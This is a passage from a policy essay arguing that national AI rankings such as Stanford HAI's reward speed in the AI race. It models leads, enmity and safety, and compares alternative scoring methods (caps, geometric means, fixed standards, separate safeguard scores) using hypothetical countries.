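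These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the researchers give one main example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and other historians might classify the cases differently. At its best, Stanford's table is like an accurate missile count, which would correct exaggerated fears. A headline about China catching up would have an effect closer to Sputnik's.

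Knowing more about the danger itself may not help either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In the model, the winner gains a large advantage, while everyone shares the harm if the race ends in catastrophe. Players race however large that catastrophe would be.

### Whether a wide lead buys time for safety

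The opposing view is that a secure lead makes AI safer. A leader with a large margin can give up some of it for testing, as Team A could with a lead of 0.5. By this reasoning, Stanford's 2023 scores, which put the United States 30 points ahead of China, should reassure Americans. A table showing such a gap might also persuade China that racing is pointless.

One could try putting the scores into the formula by treating this gap as a lead of 0.3:

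| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, the same gap can lead to anything from a likely disaster to complete safety, depending on enmity, which the ranking doesn't measure. A 30-point gap in Stanford's ranking also can't be treated as a lead of 0.3 in the model. There, a lead of 0.3 means that the leader could add 0.3 to its safety level and still match a rival that started out equally careful. Stanford's points include patents, social media posts and internet speed, so they don't show how many extra months an American company could spend on testing without falling behind.

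In the model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, and both teams may be American. Suppose that two American companies have capabilities of 1.00 and 0.95, a Chinese company has 0.60, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, because the other American company is only 0.05 behind. If the two American companies merged or agreed not to undercut each other, the lead that matters would be the 0.40 over the Chinese company, and safety would rise to 0.8. A national lead gives companies more time for safety only if those inside the country stop racing one another.

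Enmity can also cancel out the benefit of a lead. If a country's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. A table that shows a wide gap under a headline about winners and losers could have both effects. In an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) likewise finds that a trailing country holds back from using a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderate, unless it catches up.

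Stanford's scores, published in November 2024, don't appear to have calmed anyone in Washington. Wang's advertisement appeared two months later. On Trump's first day in office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that prompted fresh calls for deregulation. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it showed that "the race was very competitive". A single impressive model apparently influenced Washington more than a 30-point lead in the scores did. American politicians might have been even more alarmed without the table, but their reaction suggests that any calming effect was small.

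### The calls to slow down in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued both for allied countries to lead in AI and for slower development. In a 2024 essay, he described an "entente strategy" in which these countries develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips, according to Transformer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

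The two positions are compatible under the model. Coordination within the industry would stop the leading companies from undercutting one another, so they could use their lead over China for safety. But trying to keep rivals behind may also increase enmity and make the last step, global cooperation, harder.

The White House rejected a slowdown. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. He has also said that the country is "leading China, and all others". He seems to treat this lead as a reason to continue at full speed rather than an opportunity to spend time on safety.

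The fear behind this refusal is that China would overtake a slower United States. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project. However, the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and Chinese policy could change if an American pause offered a chance to take the lead. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with China. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

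Stanford's scoring method gives the White House's position only limited support. A country below first place loses points if it slows down alone, but the United States would have kept first place in the 2024 edition even if it had halted all its training for a year. Because the scores are relative, no country would lose points on the notable models indicator if every country produced half as many. This would not reassure someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, because a year's delay could determine which country gets there first without changing the rankings.

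## Ways to score countries without rewarding speed

Index makers could reward speed less by changing how they calculate scores. Most of the examples here reuse Ruritania, which has many data centres and tests few of its AI models, and Freedonia, which has fewer data centres and tests most of its models. In the original ranking, Ruritania scored 57 points and Freedonia scored 53.

### More weight for responsible AI

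One change needs no new data. Stanford HAI invites users of its tool to adjust the weights, so anyone can raise the Responsible AI pillar from 2 to 10. The pillar weights then add up to 43 instead of 35:

new total = (35 × old total + 8 × Responsible AI score) ÷ 43

The 2023 totals alone show that the United States would stay first even if it scored 0 on Responsible AI and China scored 100. The American total would then be 35 × 70.06 ÷ 43 = 57.0, and the Chinese total would be (35 × 40.17 + 800) ÷ 43 = 51.3. Fattorini and colleagues report that the United States submitted more responsible AI papers to leading conferences than any other country they covered. If it scored 100 on this pillar, the extra weight would raise its total to 75.6.

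Different weights would probably not change which country comes first either. A country that leads every pillar ranks first under any weights, and Stanford HAI says the United States leads "in virtually every pillar".

The extra weight could change the order further down. France was only 0.18 points behind the United Arab Emirates, and would overtake them with a Responsible AI score 0.8 points higher than theirs. But the higher rank would come from conference papers. Raising the weight takes almost no work, but it achieves little unless Stanford puts better indicators in the pillar.

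### Counting compute against a country

An index maker could instead reverse the compute score, so that the country with the most compute gets 0 and the country with the least gets 100. Ruritania's compute score would fall from 80 to 20, and Freedonia's would rise from 40 to 60. Freedonia would then lead the index 63 to 27.

A third country, Sylvania, shows the problem with this index. It has the fewest data centres because its power grid fails every evening. It also has the fewest AI specialists and tests no models. Sylvania gets 50 points, all for its lack of data centres, and ranks well above Ruritania, so the index rewards poverty as if it were safety.

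Reversed scoring also penalises beneficial uses of compute. If Freedonia built a 200-megawatt data centre for testing AI models, it would lose 5 points for compute. Even if the new centre let it match the best country on testing, it would regain only 2 points.

Governments could respond by hiding compute, for instance by keeping supercomputers off the voluntary Top500 list. That would make dangerous projects harder to find.

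A narrower version would count only compute used to train frontier models without adequate testing. This would spare the hospitals and the testing centre, but the index maker would need to know what each data centre does and what testing is adequate.

### Capping the credit for compute

With a cap, countries earn no more points for compute once they have enough. If the think tank decides that 900 megawatts is enough, that figure replaces the highest country's capacity in the formula, and every country at or above it gets 100 for compute. Ruritania and Freedonia both get 100, and Freedonia leads by 83 points to 67 overall because it tests more. Ruritania could close almost half of its data centres without losing a point. The country with 8,100 megawatts, whose addition reversed the original ranking, would no longer affect any other country's score.

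A cap preserves poor countries' incentive to build because they are below it. A cap is therefore better than reversed scoring for an index that is also meant to encourage development.

It is difficult to decide how much is enough. With a cap of 1,700 megawatts, Ruritania would lead by 67 points to 58. The two countries swap ranks at a cap of about 1,280 megawatts, so the choice of cap can decide the ranking, as weights can.

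The right cap also depends on what the compute is for. A cap of 10 watts per person might suit public services. A country of 5 million people would then stop gaining points at 50 megawatts, but a country of 300 million would keep gaining them up to 3,000 megawatts, which is more than enough to train frontier models. Caps hardly work for some indicators, such as the number of notable AI models, because it is unclear how many a country needs.

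### Scoring against fixed standards

An index maker could measure countries against a fixed standard instead of the current leader. In the earlier example, the second country lost 1.2 points in Stanford's total when the leader raised its supercomputing capacity from 100 to 200. If the top of the scale had stayed at 100, the second country would have lost no points.

Without a cap, however, a fixed scale could reward the leader more than Stanford's tool does now. The leader's indicator score would rise from 100 to 200, adding 4.6 points to its total, while Stanford's tool would add none. An index maker who wants to stop rewarding speed therefore needs both the fixed scale and the cap.

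Fixed standards are most useful for safeguards. In the Ruritania example, the best country tests 80% of its major models and gets 100 points. If every country halved its testing, the testing scores would not change. Against a fixed standard of testing every major model, Freedonia's score would drop from 72 to 36, and readers could see that safety had worsened everywhere.

Standards go out of date, since a test that was demanding two years ago may miss what a new model can do. But when the index maker revises a standard, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

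### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying the scores together, as a geometric mean does, put Freedonia ahead of Ruritania in the original example. The effects are easier to see in an index with only two parts of equal weight:

| Country | Capability | Safeguards | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 | √(90 × 20) = 42 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | √(50 × 50) = 50 |
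| C | 5 | 90 | 47.5 | √(5 × 90) = 21 |

Country A ranks above Country B under the arithmetic mean but below it under the geometric mean. A could catch up by raising its safeguards score from 20 to 28, but not by raising its capability score alone, which would have to reach 125 out of 100.

The method is well established: the United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010. But a geometric mean still rewards capability. If A raised its capability score from 90 to 100, its total would rise by 2.3 points. If its safeguards score were 80, the same increase would add 4.6 points, so the index would encourage countries with the strongest safeguards to speed up.

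The geometric mean also penalises imbalance in either direction. Country C has strong safeguards and almost no AI industry, so it probably adds very little to catastrophic risk, yet it comes last by a wide margin. Using the arithmetic mean and capping each country's total at its safeguards score would avoid this. A would drop to 20, while B and C would keep their scores of 50 and 47.5.

Zeros also need special treatment, because the country that ranks lowest on a measure scores 0, which makes its product 0. Index makers can start the scale slightly higher, but the starting point affects the result. A country with a capability score of 90 and the lowest possible safeguards score would get 9 points if the scale started at 1 and 30 if it started at 10.

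The weights matter as well. If Stanford multiplied its pillar scores together but kept their current weights, a country whose Responsible AI score dropped from 100 to 20 would lose only about 9% of its total score.

### Methods that allow no offsetting

Non-compensatory methods don't let a high score on one measure offset a low score on another, as a geometric mean still does. Fattorini and colleagues cite a review in which Salvatore Greco and colleagues find that the weighting and aggregation of composite indices draw substantial criticism.

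One method in the OECD's handbook compares countries two at a time. In each pair, each country gets the weight of every indicator on which it does better, and they split the weight of any indicator on which they tie. The size of a country's lead doesn't matter. Ruritania wins on data centres (50%), Freedonia wins on testing (20%), and they tie on specialists (30%). Ruritania beats Freedonia by 65 to 35, more decisively than in the original ranking.

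This method would stop rewarding Ruritania for extending its lead, since doubling its data centres would gain it nothing against Freedonia. But a country one megawatt behind a rival could win all the weight for compute by adding two megawatts, so close rivals would have more reason to race. Safeguards would still count for little if they had a low weight.

A stricter rule gives each country its lowest score as its total. Ruritania would get 10 for its poor testing and Freedonia would get 40. But Freedonia's lowest score is for compute, so it could raise its total only by building data centres. The rule would protect safety only if the index maker applied it to safeguards alone.

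### Two scores instead of one

The index maker could also publish separate scores for capability and safeguards, with no total, so that more compute couldn't hide weak safeguards. Readers would see that A scores 90 on capability and 20 on safeguards, while B scores 50 on both, and could decide for themselves which measure matters more.

A Federal Reserve staff note (2025) gives a general reason for splitting up a total score. Drawing on the same review by Greco and colleagues, it warns that the choice of indicators, weights and aggregation can obscure core measures of AI performance and penalise countries with different strategies. It then compares countries separately on infrastructure, investment and adoption. None of these categories covers safeguards, though, and separate scores don't help with safety unless one of them measures it.

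Stanford's sub-indices show differences between countries that a total score can hide. In 2023, the United States led China by 26 points on innovation but led the United Kingdom by only 3 on policy, governance and public engagement. Belgium ranked third on the policy sub-index but was not in the overall top ten.

Separate scores for capability and safeguards would be less memorable than a single ranking and would probably get less attention. Journalists could also ignore the safeguards score and report only which country leads on capability.

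### Levy Yeyati's adaptive index

Levy Yeyati proposes an index without ranks, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index. Every country would measure foundations such as reliable electricity, digital skills and effective institutions, as well as its ability to adapt to change. It would then choose from four modules (innovation, economic growth, social resilience and development) to fit its goals, and set the weights after consulting businesses and citizens.

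The results would show how far a country is from its own goals. Uruguay could improve its digital government without outperforming Estonia, and one country's progress would not lower another's result. Participation would be voluntary and would not affect development loans. Levy Yeyati considers this essential to keep governments from chasing scores.

His main concern is a different one, that existing indices are unfair to developing countries, especially in Latin America. They can miss services that run on cheap mobile phones, for instance, or policies that governments publish only in Spanish or Portuguese. He proposes letting countries choose what to measure, which suits a country that wants credit for a rural health service.

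It is less suitable for a country with frontier developers, because the country could choose the innovation module and skip the one on social resilience. The innovation module would track patents, start-ups and "commercialization speed", and one suggested indicator is the share of research money that goes to high-risk, high-reward AI projects. Rewarding bold research is reasonable, but this module could reward speed more directly than Stanford's tool does.

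One indicator in the social resilience module, the frequency of independent audits of high-risk AI systems, would be more relevant to safety. If Levy Yeyati moved it to the part that every country has to complete, the countries where frontier developers are based could not avoid it.

He acknowledges that countries would be hard to compare if each used different modules, so he pairs the adaptive index with a conventional one, the Composite Readiness–Preparedness Index, which does produce scores and rankings. Its rankings would bring back some of the competition the adaptive index is meant to remove, and he warns that governments might "invest for the index" if they used the composite alone.

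Organizations can also publish data on countries without ranking them. According to Fattorini and colleagues, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory covers 60 countries with 118 indicators but has no overall index, which they consider a shortcoming.

### Which changes need a new measure of safeguards

The table shows how each change would affect a country below first place.

| Change | If the country adds compute | If the leader adds compute | Needs a new measure of safeguards? |
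|---|---|---|---|
| More weight for Responsible AI | Score rises, but less than now | Score falls | Yes, to improve safety |
| Reversed scoring | Score falls | Score rises | Only for the narrower version |
| Cap | Score rises up to the cap | No effect | No |
| Geometric mean | Score rises, but less if safeguards are weak | Score falls | Yes |
| Separate scores | Capability score rises | Capability score falls | Yes |
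| Fixed standards | Score rises | No effect | Only to set standards for safeguards |

Such a measure would be hard to build. In its 2026 chapter on responsible AI, Stanford HAI finds that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. Almost all leading developers publish results from capability tests, but few publish results from responsible AI tests. These gaps are in the data on individual AI systems, and a national score would also have to cover laws, inspectors and whether companies comply. Even the closest existing attempt, the Global Index for AI Safety, relies partly on counts of research papers.

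The choice of test can also change the result. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, several frontier models got good ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around its protections. An index that used only the ratings for normal use would make a country's companies look safer than they are against a determined attacker.

Averaging safeguards into one score would let a country make up for poor security with good privacy, even though privacy does nothing to stop someone from designing a pathogen. Stanford HAI also cites studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse, which an average could hide. For catastrophic risk, a few specific measures would be a better start, such as the share of frontier models that independent experts test for the ability to help someone make biological weapons.

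### The case for a clearer label

Stanford HAI and Tortoise could reply that an index of AI activity should measure activity, just as a count of nuclear power stations should include the dangerous ones. If Stanford subtracted points for compute, its total score would no longer show where AI activity is.

Capping the compute score would remove a useful figure even for people who worry about catastrophic risk. With a cap of 900 megawatts, Freedonia gets the same compute score as the country with 8,100, although that country could train far larger models. Anyone deciding where safety inspections matter most would want the uncapped figure. On this view, the problem is that readers mistake activity for success, and the remedy is a clearer label, such as a statement beside every total that the score doesn't measure safety or welfare.

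This is a good argument for keeping an activity index, and a label would be easy to add. But it would have to change more than a footnote, because "vibrancy" sounds like praise, and Fattorini and colleagues write that their assessment highlights countries' "strengths and areas for potential improvement", which implies that more activity is better. A neutral name such as "AI activity index" would still appear in headlines that leave out the explanation.

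Stanford's total would also have to match the label. Responsible AI is important enough to justify publishing figures on it, but that doesn't make them measures of activity, so Stanford could report them separately. Even then, a government that wanted a higher rank would have just as much reason to build data centres, because changing the label doesn't change the scores.
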